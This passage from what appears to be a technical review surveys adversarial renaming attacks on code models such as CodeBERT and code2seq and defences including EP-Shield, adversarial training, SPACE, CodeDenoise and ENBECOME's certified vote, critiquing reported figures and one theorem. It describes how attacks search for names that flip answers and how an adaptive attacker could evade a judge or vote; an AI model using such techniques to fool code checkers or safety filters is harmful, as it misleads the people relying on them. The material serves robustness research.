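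GPT-4's scores agree well with the programmers' scores, but the agreement is easy to overstate. On MHM's examples, the two matched exactly 86% of the time. However, GPT-4 gave a score of 1 to between 75% and 97% of MHM's examples, depending on the model and task, so a judge that always answered 1 would match the programmers about as often. On ALERT's examples, which take more judgement to score, they matched exactly only 49% of the time. The programmers may have rated only part of the test set, since its 25,000 or so examples would come to over 4,000 each if they shared them out.

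### EP-Shield

Mu and colleagues then used these judgements to build a defence, EP-Shield. GPT-4 scored the attacked programs and also renamed their identifiers to something more sensible. The researchers kept the roughly 46,000 renamed versions that made the victim's answer correct again. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on both the scores and the renamings. The fine-tuned model works as a judge, which scores incoming programs, and as a purifier, which replaces names that look out of place before the victim sees the code. The victim needs no retraining.

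In one example, an attack renamed `float4`, a method that builds a number from four bytes, to `F256`, and the victim model summarized it as "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". The purifier changed `F256` to `calculateFloat` and `mant` to `mantissa`, and the summary became "Calculate a float from four bytes". The purifier only has to find sensible names, not recover the originals, which it has never seen.

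The table compares EP-Shield with GPT-4 used for the same task and with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the victim model further on attacked programs. Each figure is the share of adversarial examples, across all four attacks, on which the victim model's answer became correct.

| Victim and task | Adversarial fine-tuning | GPT-4 | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 89.3% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
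| CodeBERT, defects | 92.2% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| CodeBERT, summaries | 74.7% | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| CodeGPT, clones | 20.8% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| CodeGPT, defects | 88.5% | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| CodeGPT, summaries | 65.9% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| PLBART, clones | 89.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| PLBART, defects | 87.5% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| PLBART, summaries | 80.2% | 91.0% | 89.7% |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 83.36% over adversarial fine-tuning. This is a difference in percentage points for a single attack, ALERT, against CodeGPT on clone detection (the detailed results give 83.63, so two digits were probably swapped). Fine-tuning failed badly in that one case. The typical gain across the table is about nine points, and fine-tuning was slightly better on PLBART's defect detector.

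EP-Shield also restored between 87% and 99.5% of answers on defect detection under RNNS, an attack it was not trained on. On authorship attribution, a new task, it restored only 69% to 77%, compared with 58% to 65% for fine-tuning. The lower figures are unsurprising, because a sensible name is not necessarily the one the code's author would have used.

It is less certain how much of the success comes from sensible names. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen already restored between 64% and 81% of CodeBERT's clone detection answers. An attack stops as soon as the answer flips, so many adversarial examples are probably close to the point where it would flip back, and almost any further renaming might be enough. Mu and colleagues did not compare the purifier with random renaming, which would have tested this.

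The judge also raises false alarms. With the cut-off at a score of 2, it flagged 3.9% of clean programs from the defect detection data, 6.1% from clone detection and 9.5% from summarization. If one program in a thousand is an attack, that means between 39 and 95 false alarms for each attack. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary renaming, but the renaming could change a correct answer, and the reported rates don't include those cases. Raising the cut-off to 3 catches more attacks but flags between 7% and 17% of clean programs.

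The defence rates in the table measure the purifier on attacked programs, without the judge first selecting which ones to purify. If only programs with a score of 1 or 2 went to the purifier, about 15% of ALERT's examples and 25% of BeamAttack's would reach the victim model unchanged, based on GPT-4's scores. An attacker who knew about the judge could search only among names that score 3 or higher, just as an attacker could search only among names that pass the distance filter for code2vec. Mu and colleagues propose using the score as a constraint in future attacks. Even without that constraint, 47% of BeamAttack's successful examples against PLBART's summaries scored 3 or more.

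## Training on worst-case rewrites

Adversarial training changes the victim model, unlike EP-Shield, which changes a program before the model reads it. The developer attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights so that it answers correctly on the rewrites that most degrade its performance.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that make the average loss as small as possible:

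```
minimize over w:   average over (x, y) of L(w, x, y)
```

Here x is a program, y the correct answer and L the loss. For a classifier, L is usually −ln p, where p is the model's confidence in y. Now suppose an attacker may apply k rewrites in a row, chosen from a fixed set of kinds. Let q be one such sequence, including details such as the new names, and let q(x) be the program that results. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this attacker a k-adversary. The attacker wants the sequence with the highest loss, and putting that loss into the training objective gives

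```
minimize over w:   average over (x, y) of [ max over q of L(w, q(x), y) ]
```

If the inner maximum, the loss on the worst permitted rewrite of a program, is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the model gives the right answer a probability above 50% on every permitted rewrite. No other label can then be more probable, so no permitted rewrite can change the model's answer.

The two objectives can rank models differently. Suppose model A has 95% confidence in the right answer on the original program and 30% after the worst renaming, while model B has 85% and 70%. Their ordinary losses are 0.05 and 0.16, so A is better under the ordinary objective. Their worst-case losses are 1.20 and 0.36, so B is better under the min-max objective, although it is less confident on ordinary code. To limit that drop in confidence, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained with a weight of 0.4 on the ordinary loss and 0.6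 on the worst-case loss.

### Why the worst rewrite is hard to find

Renaming alone allows too many versions of a program to try them all. Applying several rewrites in sequence multiplies the choices. Eight kinds of rewrite give 32,768 sequences of length five, not counting the choice of names.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. The proof starts from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether there is a string that several finite automata all accept. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in certain states.

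The proof turns that question into an attack:

1. Write a program with one variable per automaton, and set each variable to its automaton's starting state.
2. Allow a rewrite that takes a letter and changes each variable's value to the state its automaton would move to on reading that letter. Also allow a rewrite that does nothing.
3. Set the loss to 1 if every variable holds an accepting state, and to 0 otherwise.

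A sequence of rewrites now spells out a string, and the attacker can reach a loss of 1 exactly when the automata accept a common string. With m automata of at most n states each, the shortest such string has at most n^m letters, so the attacker gets k = n^m rewrites.

The theorem has limited relevance to practical attacks. It requires extremely long sequences, and its rewrite changes the values stored in variables, which preserves behaviour only if nothing uses those values. Unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong, the theorem rules out a method that solves every case quickly, but an attack with one or five rewrites is difficult mainly because there are so many possible names.

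### Sketches with holes

To approximate the worst rewrite, Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search in two. They enumerate the kinds of rewrite and leave the names to a gradient. Applying a rewrite without choosing its name produces a program sketch, which is a program with a hole in it:

```java
boolean isEmpty() {
    if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }
    return size == 0;
}
```

For each sketch, the attack then uses a single gradient step, a version of DAMP's, to fill the hole with the token that should raise the loss most. It runs the model on the completed programs and keeps the one with the highest loss.

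Rewriting tools work on a program's syntax tree, but the model takes tokens or paths through the tree as input, and converting between these forms at every training step would be too slow. The researchers therefore generated all the sketches beforehand and only refilled their holes during training.

The researchers used three further shortcuts to make training practical. They trained against one rewrite at a time (k = 1). They refilled the holes only once per pass over the data, or once every two passes for the slower model. For each batch of programs, they chose the one kind of rewrite with the highest total loss, instead of the worst kind for each program. That total can never exceed the sum of each program's own worst loss, so the model trained against a weaker attacker than the one in the formula.

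### Results for two models that name methods

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained two types of model to predict a method's name from its body, using two Java and two Python data sets with 150,000 training examples each. Seq2seq reads the program as a list of word pieces, and code2seq reads a sample of paths between the leaves of the syntax tree.

Of the eight rewrites, those that add text lowered the scores of ordinarily trained models the most. On the data set java-small, wrapping the method in try/catch lowered seq2seq's F1 by 9.4 points, and adding a print statement lowered code2seq's by 10.2. Unrolling one pass of a while loop, which leaves the attacker no token to choose, barely reduced F1. Another rewrite renames an object's field inside a single method. Unless the rest of the class changes too, the method then refers to a different field or to none.

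The table gives F1 scores on java-small. Random augmentation adds one randomly rewritten copy of each program to the training data. The next row is for a method that chooses the worst kind of rewrite but fills the hole at random.

| Model | Training | No attack | One rewrite | Five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| seq2seq | Random augmentation | 38.8 | 27.8 | 23.5 |
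| seq2seq | Worst kind, random names | 40.0 | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| seq2seq | Worst kind, gradient-chosen names | 40.7 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| code2seq | Ordinary | 41.4 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| code2seq | Random augmentation | 42.3 | 23.4 | 14.5 |
| code2seq | Worst kind, random names | 42.3 | 28.1 | 22.4 |
| code2seq | Worst kind, gradient-chosen names | 43.6 | 31.6 | 27.3 |

Training against one rewrite also helped against five, which makes the k = 1 shortcut reasonable. However, the five-rewrite attack was weaker than it could have been, because it tried only ten random sequences out of 32,768 for each program. On the other Java data set, trying 50 sequences lowered the hardened seq2seq's score from 29.7 to 27.4, and the score was still falling slowly.

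Gradient-chosen names mattered less on the other three data sets. There, adversarial training raised seq2seq's score under one rewrite by 15 to 16 points, and training on the worst kind of rewrite with randomly chosen names was enough to gain 11 to 14 of those points.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary code, but here seq2seq's score there rose on every data set, by 2.9 to 7.5 points. Part of its improvement under attack therefore comes from being a better model overall. The attack also removed a smaller share of its score. On the second Java data set, it removed 47% of the normally trained model's F1 and 13% of the adversarially trained model's.

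Adversarial training raised seq2seq's score under attack by about 14 points, averaged over the data sets, but code2seq's by only about 6. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that code2seq gained less because it reads programs as syntax-tree paths. A tree with 20 leaves has 190 pairs of leaves, each joined by a path. If a variable occupies four of the leaves, 70 of the 190 paths start or end at it, so renaming it changes 20% of the leaves but 37% of the paths. Another possibility is that code2seq trained on more outdated adversarial names, since they were updated half as often.

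### Abstaining and pruning

At about the same time, Pavol Bielik and Martin Vechev found in *Adversarial Robustness for Code* that adversarial training alone did little for a different task, predicting the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. The attacker may make any change that keeps the types the same, even if it changes what the program does, such as replacing the number 2 with 7.

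The robustness score is the share of all test cases on which the model either answers correctly or declines to answer, no matter which of about 1,300 changes the attacker tries. Cases the model got wrong before any change count against it.

| Model | Ordinary training: accuracy / robustness | Adversarial training: accuracy / robustness |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% / 44.9% | 87.5% / 51.9% |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% / 52.4% | 87.1% / 55.1% |
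| GCN | 82.6% / 49.1% | 81.9% / 49.3% |
| GNT | 89.3% / 47.4% | 88.3% / 50.0% |
| GGNN | 86.7% / 52.1% | 86.1% / 57.9% |

Adversarial training raised robustness by between 0.2 and 7 points and lowered accuracy by about one point. Bielik and Vechev attribute the limited gain to the amount of code that the models take as input. A program may have hundreds of lines, and if every prediction depends on every line, an edit anywhere can disturb all the predictions.

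One defence removes the parts of a program that are irrelevant to a prediction. It uses graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph built from the syntax tree. A solver looks for the smallest set of edges that still connects each prediction to the nodes that matter for it, as measured by the gradient. For a prediction about the result of a call to `parseInt`, the function's name and number of arguments may be enough. Once no path leads from a variable to the prediction, renaming that variable cannot change the prediction, so the attacker has fewer places to try.

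They also let the model abstain. Training adds a "no answer" label, and the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. They train several models in sequence. The first answers the easy cases, and they add its answers to the program as annotations before training the next model on the remaining cases. At the strictest threshold, a sequence of seven GNT models answered about 30% of the cases and was 99.98% robust.

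That figure can be misleading, because a model that never answers would score 100%. Of the cases that GNT answered correctly, 90% stayed correct under every change tried, and in the other 10% at least one change made it abstain. This would be a weakness in a defect detector unless a person checked the functions on which it abstained.

The results are more useful when a final model has to answer every remaining case. With the full method, GGNN reached 87.7% accuracy and 67.0% robustness, compared with 86.7% and 52.1% after ordinary training. Dividing robustness by accuracy gives the share of correct answers that survive attack, so the attack success rate fell from about 40% to about 24%. GNT's robustness rose from 47.4% to 62.3%, but its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Training ten models in sequence takes ten times as long as training one.

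### Fine-tuning on stored examples

A less compute-intensive defence runs the attack once and trains on the stored results. Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on each victim model's training set and kept one rewrite per program. If ALERT failed on a program, they kept the rewrite that lowered the victim's confidence most. They then added these rewrites to the original training data and fine-tuned the model further. Defect detection has about 22,000 training functions, and the attack used roughly 1,900 queries per program in Du and colleagues' runs. At that rate, attacking the whole training set would take about 42 million queries, which is practical only for a small model.

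They report that this improved robustness against ALERT by 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT. These numbers are the hardened models' accuracy on the adversarial examples ALERT had found against the original models. The original models scored 0% on these examples because the set included only examples they had misclassified.

Almost any change to the weights would raise a score of zero. Wen and colleagues found that only a quarter to a third of the adversarial examples for one small model also fooled another. Replacing the victim with a different, undefended model might therefore give a score of 67% to 75% on the victim's old examples. This comparison is rough, because a retrained copy of the same model probably shares more weaknesses with it than an unrelated model does, but it suggests that the real effect is much smaller than 87 points.

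The better test is to run new attacks against the hardened model. Wen and colleagues ran both tests on the same models and tasks they used to compare searches. The table shows attack success rates averaged over seven attacks.

| Candidate names | Before fine-tuning | After, on stored examples | After, with a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT's | 46.3% | 22.8% | 37.1% |
| Code-based | 50.4% | 23.4% | 40.8% |

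On stored examples, fine-tuning seems to halve the success rate. Against a new search it lowers it by only nine or ten points. The searcher just finds other names that the model hasn't learned to ignore. (The paper gives 37.09% as the average after fine-tuning, but this covers only ALERT's candidates.)

In some cases the defence made models easier to attack. Defect detectors fine-tuned on the results of greedy search with ALERT's candidates became slightly more vulnerable to greedy search. Fine-tuning on unguided random renamings did worse still, and even the attack success rate on stored examples rose by six points.

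Wen and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by about 11 points on average. Fine-tuning on random renamings raised it by 10.7, so most of that gain probably doesn't depend on adversarial examples. On authorship attribution, accuracy rose by 22.22 points for nearly every attack. Further training on a small data set is a more likely explanation for this than the particular examples the attacks produced.

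### Shifting the embeddings

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoid searching for names altogether. Their method, SPACE, adds a small shift to the embeddings of identifiers and looks for the shift that raises the loss most:

```
minimize over w:   average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(w, E(x) + δ, y) ],  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

E(x) is the list of embeddings for the program's tokens, δ is the shift and ε limits its size. Embeddings are lists of ordinary numbers, so the gradient applies to them directly, with no need to convert the result back into a real name. Each training step works like this:

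1. Give every piece of every identifier a shift of zero.
2. Copy each identifier's shift to all the places where the identifier occurs. Leave keywords and operators alone.
3. Compute the loss, and its gradients for the weights and the shifts.
4. Move each shift in the direction that raises the loss, and scale it back if it exceeds ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 K times, then update the weights with the average of their K gradients.

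Using one shift per identifier imitates renaming, which changes every occurrence of the identifier in the same way. This training requires K gradient calculations per batch, compared with one in ordinary training.

The table shows results for GraphCodeBERT on defect detection. The last two columns are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
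| Ordinary | 64.06% | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Added copies with rewritten code | 63.47% | 56.24% | 75.91% |
| Worst shift of every token | 64.45% | 52.36% | 73.53% |
| Random shift of identifiers | 65.08% | 50.27% | 69.54% |
| SPACE | 66.12% | 44.32% | 65.89% |

Li and colleagues call the data set Defects4J, but they cite and describe Zhou and colleagues' Devign. The success rates in their "ordinary" row match those in the ALERT paper to two decimal places, so they probably took them from there. The comparison with added copies is safer because Li and colleagues ran that control themselves, and SPACE beats it by 10 to 12 points on both attacks.

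SPACE also raised accuracy on ordinary code, by two points for GraphCodeBERT and almost four for CodeBERT. But the hardened detector still gets only about 23% of all functions right under the ALERT attack, up from 15% before hardening, assuming every correctly classified function has a variable to rename.

The size limit may explain part of the remaining weakness. SPACE trains the model to ignore small changes to each name's embedding, but an attacker replaces the whole name, and the new name's embedding can lie well outside the limit.

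### Attacks that the training left out

A hardened model may have learned to ignore names, or it may only recognise the rewrites it saw in training. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) proposes a test to distinguish these cases, using 11 kinds of rewrite, including renamed parameters, unexecuted code and added comments. For each kind, the test trains a model on programs rewritten that way, then evaluates it on the same kind and on each of the others.

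Suppose a detector scores 60 on ordinary code and 50 on code changed by either of two rewrites. After training on the first rewrite, it scores 59 against that rewrite but only 51 against the second. The detector has adapted to one rewrite instead of learning which features of code to ignore.

Most of the evidence so far covers only easier versions of this test. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' five-rewrite attack uses only the eight kinds of rewrite that the model trained on. Yang and colleagues tested their hardened models on examples from MHM, restricted to ALERT's candidate names, so only the search differed from ALERT's. Accuracy was 68% for CodeBERT and 76% for GraphCodeBERT, about 20 and 16 points lower than on ALERT's examples.

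SPACE does better here because it lowered the success of both attacks without training on real renamings. It also helped with rewrites other than renaming. When Li and colleagues applied three of the most damaging rewrites from Ramakrishnan and colleagues' suite to the code in a search task, GraphCodeBERT's score fell by 6.6 points after ordinary training and 2.1 after SPACE.

In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained on one kind of change and tested on another, but the changes do not preserve behaviour. Two of them put a program's tokens in the order of a walk through its syntax tree, so the result no longer runs, and a third deletes part of the tree. When tested on depth-first order in the translation task, CodeT5 scored 46.94 BLEU if it had been trained on that order and 67.55 if it had been trained on the other one.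 It is hard to believe that training on a different order works better without an explanation, and the paper offers none.

The fourth change replaces the function's name with a random word, which is closer to a real renaming attack. On translation between Java and C#, this lowered PLBART's score from 80.69 to 60.05, and adversarial training raised it to 81.21. But the training still used the original translation as the correct answer, so it rewarded the model for restoring a name that was no longer in the input.

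Adversarial training adds no filter for an adaptive attacker to evade, so the attacker can attack the hardened model directly, as Wen and colleagues did. A stronger attacker would also search harder than the developer did. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a single gradient step both to train and to test, and did not try the deeper search that Yefet and colleagues had used against code2vec. Training against a one-step attack can give a model misleading gradients, which stop that attack without making the model robust. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results give some evidence that this did not happen to their model. On java-small, gradient-chosen names still hurt the hardened seq2seq more than random names did (scores of 32.0 and 34.8 for one rewrite), so the gradient was still useful for choosing names.

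### What it costs to train this way

Computing time has been a bigger drawback than lost accuracy on ordinary code. Accuracy fell by about a point in Bielik and Vechev's experiments with adversarial training alone and rose in most of the others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues needed two hours to fill the holes in 200,000 sketches for code2seq. At that speed, refilling eight sketches for each of 150,000 training programs would take about 12 hours, and 20 passes over the data would require about ten refills. Sketches with a single rewrite may be faster to fill, since the two hours were for sketches with five rewrites.

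This helps explain why work on large language models mostly uses fixed, pre-made changes. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes adversarial training through data augmentation as the main defence against disguised code, though its setting is partly different because the attacker is hiding malicious code from safety filters. According to the survey, such training can make a model worse on ordinary code and still leave it open to new kinds of attack. It recommends developing rewriting tools that are varied and provably correct.

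Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. They fine-tuned six code-generating models on 33 versions of a data set, 32 of them with changes, and tested the resulting 198 models on problems from HumanEval and MBPP. Training on changed data usually lowered Robust Drop, the share of solved problems that the changes cause a model to fail, by about 4 to 6%. It also led models to solve about 1 to 3% fewer ordinary problems than fine-tuning on unchanged data did. Models that were fragile to begin with gained most.

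These changes, which include typos, synonyms, and sentences translated into another language and back, affect the English description of the problem and not the code. The training data was also fixed in advance, with no search for the change that would hurt each model most. For small models reading code, that kind of augmentation gave the weakest and least reliable protection. It did not protect code2seq against gradient-chosen names on java-small, and it left GraphCodeBERT about as easy to attack as before.

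## Defences at prediction time and certified robustness

Adversarial training needs access to a model's weights, and the developer has to repeat it for every new model. Other defences change the program before the model processes it, without changing the model. EP-Shield, for example, replaces odd names. Some of these defences only try to correct wrong answers, while others also try to prove that renaming up to a certain number of identifiers, called the program's certified radius, cannot change the answer.

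### CodeDenoise: replacing the names behind a mistake

Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, set out to correct the ordinary mistakes of a finished model. (Tian and Chen also worked on CODA.) They suspected that misleading names cause many of these mistakes. In their example, a model labels a Python bubble sort as a selection sort because one variable is called `a1_selection`. Renaming it to `count` corrects the label. Their tool, CodeDenoise, works as follows:

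1. Make as many copies of the program as it has identifiers. In each copy, rename one random identifier to a random name from the model's vocabulary that the program does not already use.
2. Run the model on the copies. If their most common answer matches the answer on the original program, return that answer. Otherwise, treat the original answer as suspect.
3. Rank the identifiers of a suspect program by attention, the weight that the model's layers give to each token. An identifier gets the score of its highest-scoring token, averaged over all layers.
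4. Hide the top identifier, let a version of CodeBERT propose a replacement, rename the identifier everywhere and run the model again.
5. If the answer changes, return the new answer. If not, keep the new name only if it lowered the model's confidence in the old answer, and move on to the next identifier. If none is left, return the original answer.

The CodeBERT in step 4 was trained further on programs the model classifies correctly, so it tends to propose names the model handles well.

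Steps 4 and 5 closely resemble ALERT's greedy search. They look for any change of answer, so they can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a data set of contest programs labelled by defect type, CodeDenoise made 0.28% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 13.32% without the check in step 2.

Tian and colleagues tested CodeDenoise on 18 models, made by fine-tuning CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on six classification data sets. It corrected 21.91% of the models' mistakes and made 0.09% of their correct answers wrong, taking an average of 0.48 seconds per program. They also fine-tuned each model further on half of its test set and compared this with CodeDenoise on the other half. CodeDenoise raised average accuracy from 91.1% to 93.0%, while the further fine-tuning raised it to 91.4%.

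The table shows what happened when they replaced one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.91% | 0.09% |
| Finds suspect answers by the model's own uncertainty | 16.91% | 0.52% |
| Replaces identifiers in random order | 14.65% | 0.41% |
| Takes new names from ordinary CodeBERT | 15.50% | 0.34% |
| Takes new names at random | 10.84% | 0.52% |

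CodeDenoise's weakest part is finding the model's mistakes. When Tian and colleagues gave it the contest programs that the model had got wrong, it corrected 41% of them instead of 21%.

The CodeDenoise paper reports only a preliminary test on adversarial examples, using ALERT's examples against the three models for contest programs. CodeDenoise flagged 90.59% of the examples and corrected 56.17% "of them", which could mean 56% of all the examples or 56% of the flagged ones (51% of all). ALERT had searched against the undefended models, so the test does not show how CodeDenoise would do against an attacker who searched for names that survive it. CodeDenoise also needs the model's attention weights, which hosted models do not usually provide.

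Tian and colleagues also tried returning the most common answer from step 2 without looking for better names, which corrected only 1.47% of the mistakes on the contest programs. A majority vote is therefore a poor way to fix ordinary mistakes, but the methods that offer a guarantee are based on it.

### Randomized smoothing

A model that withstands one attack may still fail on rewrites that the attack did not try. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee for image classifiers that holds whatever attack an adversary uses. The method adds random noise to every pixel of many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

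The guarantee comes from the overlap between noisy copies of the original image and noisy copies of one that an attacker has changed slightly. Because the noise is much larger than the change, the classifier receives nearly the same mixture of inputs in both cases, and the vote can shift only a little. An answer that had a large majority on the original image therefore still wins.

For noise with standard deviation σ, and a winning answer that gets a share p of the votes when there are two labels, the radius is

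```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, so no change to the image of total size below 0.64 can alter the answer. For scale, turning one black pixel white can be a change of size 1. The proof works for any classifier, including large neural networks, but the noise makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was provably right under any change of size up to 0.5.

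An attacker cannot change a name by a small amount, so a guarantee for code has to count how many names have changed. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, had already solved the equivalent problem for pixels. Their method keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of h and replaces all the others with a special symbol that means "no information". If an attacker changes r pixels, the share of copies that keep at least one of them is

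```
Δ = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A copy that keeps none of the changed pixels is identical to the matching copy of the original image, so the classifier gives the same answer on both. Only the remaining copies can change their votes, and no answer's share can move by more than Δ. If the winning share minus Δ is still above one half, the answer cannot change.

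On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels. For eight changed pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the winning answer needs more than 88% of the votes. More than half of the test images met that condition.

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied the idea to English text by replacing random words with the mask token that BERT-style models see in training. They report a guarantee against any change to five words for more than half of a set of news items. Guarantees of this kind lower accuracy. In a comparison on news items in *MaskPure* (2024), masking 40% of the words gave a median radius of one word and 96.2% accuracy, while masking 90% gave a radius of five words and 91.1% accuracy.

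### ENBECOME: a vote over edited names

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* introduces ENBECOME, which its developers believe is the first method to give code models certified robustness. It makes 100 copies of a program. In each copy it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and edits their letters, making the same edit everywhere a name occurs. An edit inserts, replaces or deletes a character, so `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. The model classifies all the copies, and ENBECOME returns the most common answer. It needs only the model's labels, not its confidence scores or weights, and requires no further training.

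The edits could occasionally make two names the same or delete a one-letter name. This matters less here than in an attack because nobody runs the copies.

Write g(x, y) for the share of all possible edited copies of program x that the model labels y. The theorem states that if x and x′ differ in at most r identifiers, then

```
g(x, y) − g(x′, y) ≤ Δ · g_high(x, y)
```

Here g_high is an upper estimate of g, and Δ is Levine and Feizi's formula with h identifiers instead of pixels. The paper first defines k as the number of edited identifiers and later, in the proof, as the number left alone. Only the second definition can give a useful guarantee. Under the first, with ten identifiers and k = 9, a single renaming would make Δ equal to 0.9, and no vote could satisfy the condition.

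Because 100 copies are only a sample, ENBECOME estimates a low and a high value for the true share, and it sets the chance that the low value is too high at one in a thousand. The answer is certified for r renamings if

```
g_low(x, y) − Δ · g_high(x, y) > 0.5
```

Suppose a function has ten identifiers, so each copy leaves one name unedited and Δ is r/10. If 90 of the 100 copies get the label "flawed", the low estimate is 0.775 and the high estimate is 0.964. If all 100 copies agree, the estimates are 0.933 and almost exactly 1. The table shows the left-hand side of the condition.

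| Names changed (r) | Δ | 90 of 100 votes | 100 of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The radius is two names for the 90-vote program and four for the unanimous one. When each copy keeps one name, the radius is less than half the number of identifiers, however many copies the defender makes.

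### How much the vote helps

The researchers tested ENBECOME on CodeBERT against three attacks and compared it with SPACE and RoPGen, two defences that train the model further. RoPGen trains on rewrites of coding style. The table shows attack success rates.

| Task | Attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | MHM | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
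| Defect detection | ALERT | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
| Defect detection | CODA | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Clone detection | MHM | 8.71% | 2.19% | 5.76% | 0.95% |
| Clone detection | ALERT | 17.73% | 3.92% | 10.64% | 1.36% |
| Clone detection | CODA | 38.10% | 10.51% | 21.03% | 1.68% |

On defect detection, the average attack success rate fell from 42.43% to 9.74%. The abstract reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy, but in the detailed results accuracy rises by 0.29 points, from 61.86% to 62.15%. Other models lost accuracy, as the next table shows for defect detection under ALERT.

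| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31% | 63.10% | 79.11% | 25.46% |
| CodeT5 | 64.20% | 63.61% | 77.88% | 13.32% |
| StarCoder | 50.14% | 49.01% | 86.54% | 30.04% |
| CodeLlama | 48.16% | 45.75% | 68.74% | 28.65% |

The functions printed in the paper come from FFmpeg and QEMU, so the data set is probably Devign, where always answering "clean" would be right about 55% of the time. StarCoder and CodeLlama do worse than that before any attack, so the lower attack success rates against them are weak evidence of whether the vote would protect a useful detector. With the vote, the CodeBERT detector gets about 56% of functions right under ALERT, if the attack started from the functions it had classified correctly. That is far better than the 33% it would get without the vote, but hardly better than always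 answering "clean".

The vote probably works because almost any further renaming can undo an attack, which may also explain part of EP-Shield's success. In the paper's plots, most edited copies of an adversarial example get the correct label again. This fragility would also explain why voting hardly helped Tian and colleagues, who tested it on the model's ordinary mistakes rather than on programs that a search had pushed across the decision boundary.

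An attacker who knows about the vote can look for names that fool most of the edited copies. The researchers define attack success rate as the share of a prepared set of adversarial examples that the model gets wrong, which suggests that they reused stored examples instead of running new searches against the vote. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuning, the defence looked much stronger against stored examples than against new searches. A new search against the vote would take a lot of compute, since ALERT's roughly 1,900 queries per program would need 190,000 runs of the model.

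### Whether character edits justify the guarantee

Levine and Feizi's proof relies on the original and attacked images producing identical copies when all the attacker's changes are among the pixels that a copy hides. ENBECOME's proof assumes the same about names and describes the edited identifiers as "masked", but editing a name does not hide it. If an attack renames `buffer` to `queue`, the edited copies of the original contain names such as `bufer` and `bufQfer`, while those of the attacked program contain names such as `quue` and `quePue`. These copies differ, so the model can give different answers.

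An invented detector shows that the theorem is false as stated. It answers "clean" if any name in the program is longer than 50 characters, and "flawed" otherwise. For a flawed function with ten short names, the random edits lengthen names by a few characters at most, so all 100 copies are labelled "flawed" and the certified radius is four. If one variable is renamed to a string of 500 characters, the edits delete some characters and insert others, but the name stays far longer than 50 characters in practically every copy, and those copies are labelled "clean". A single renaming has therefore changed an answer that was certified against four. No real detector is this crude, but the theorem is meant to hold for any model.

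The proof needs each randomly edited copy to be equally likely to come from the original program or the renamed one. The researchers argue that a sequence of insertions, replacements and deletions can turn any name into any other, which is true but not sufficient. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing in general as a guarantee about averages when an attack shifts the distribution of the noisy inputs. A few random edits to `buffer` and `queue` produce sets of copies that barely overlap, so the shift is close to the largest possible.

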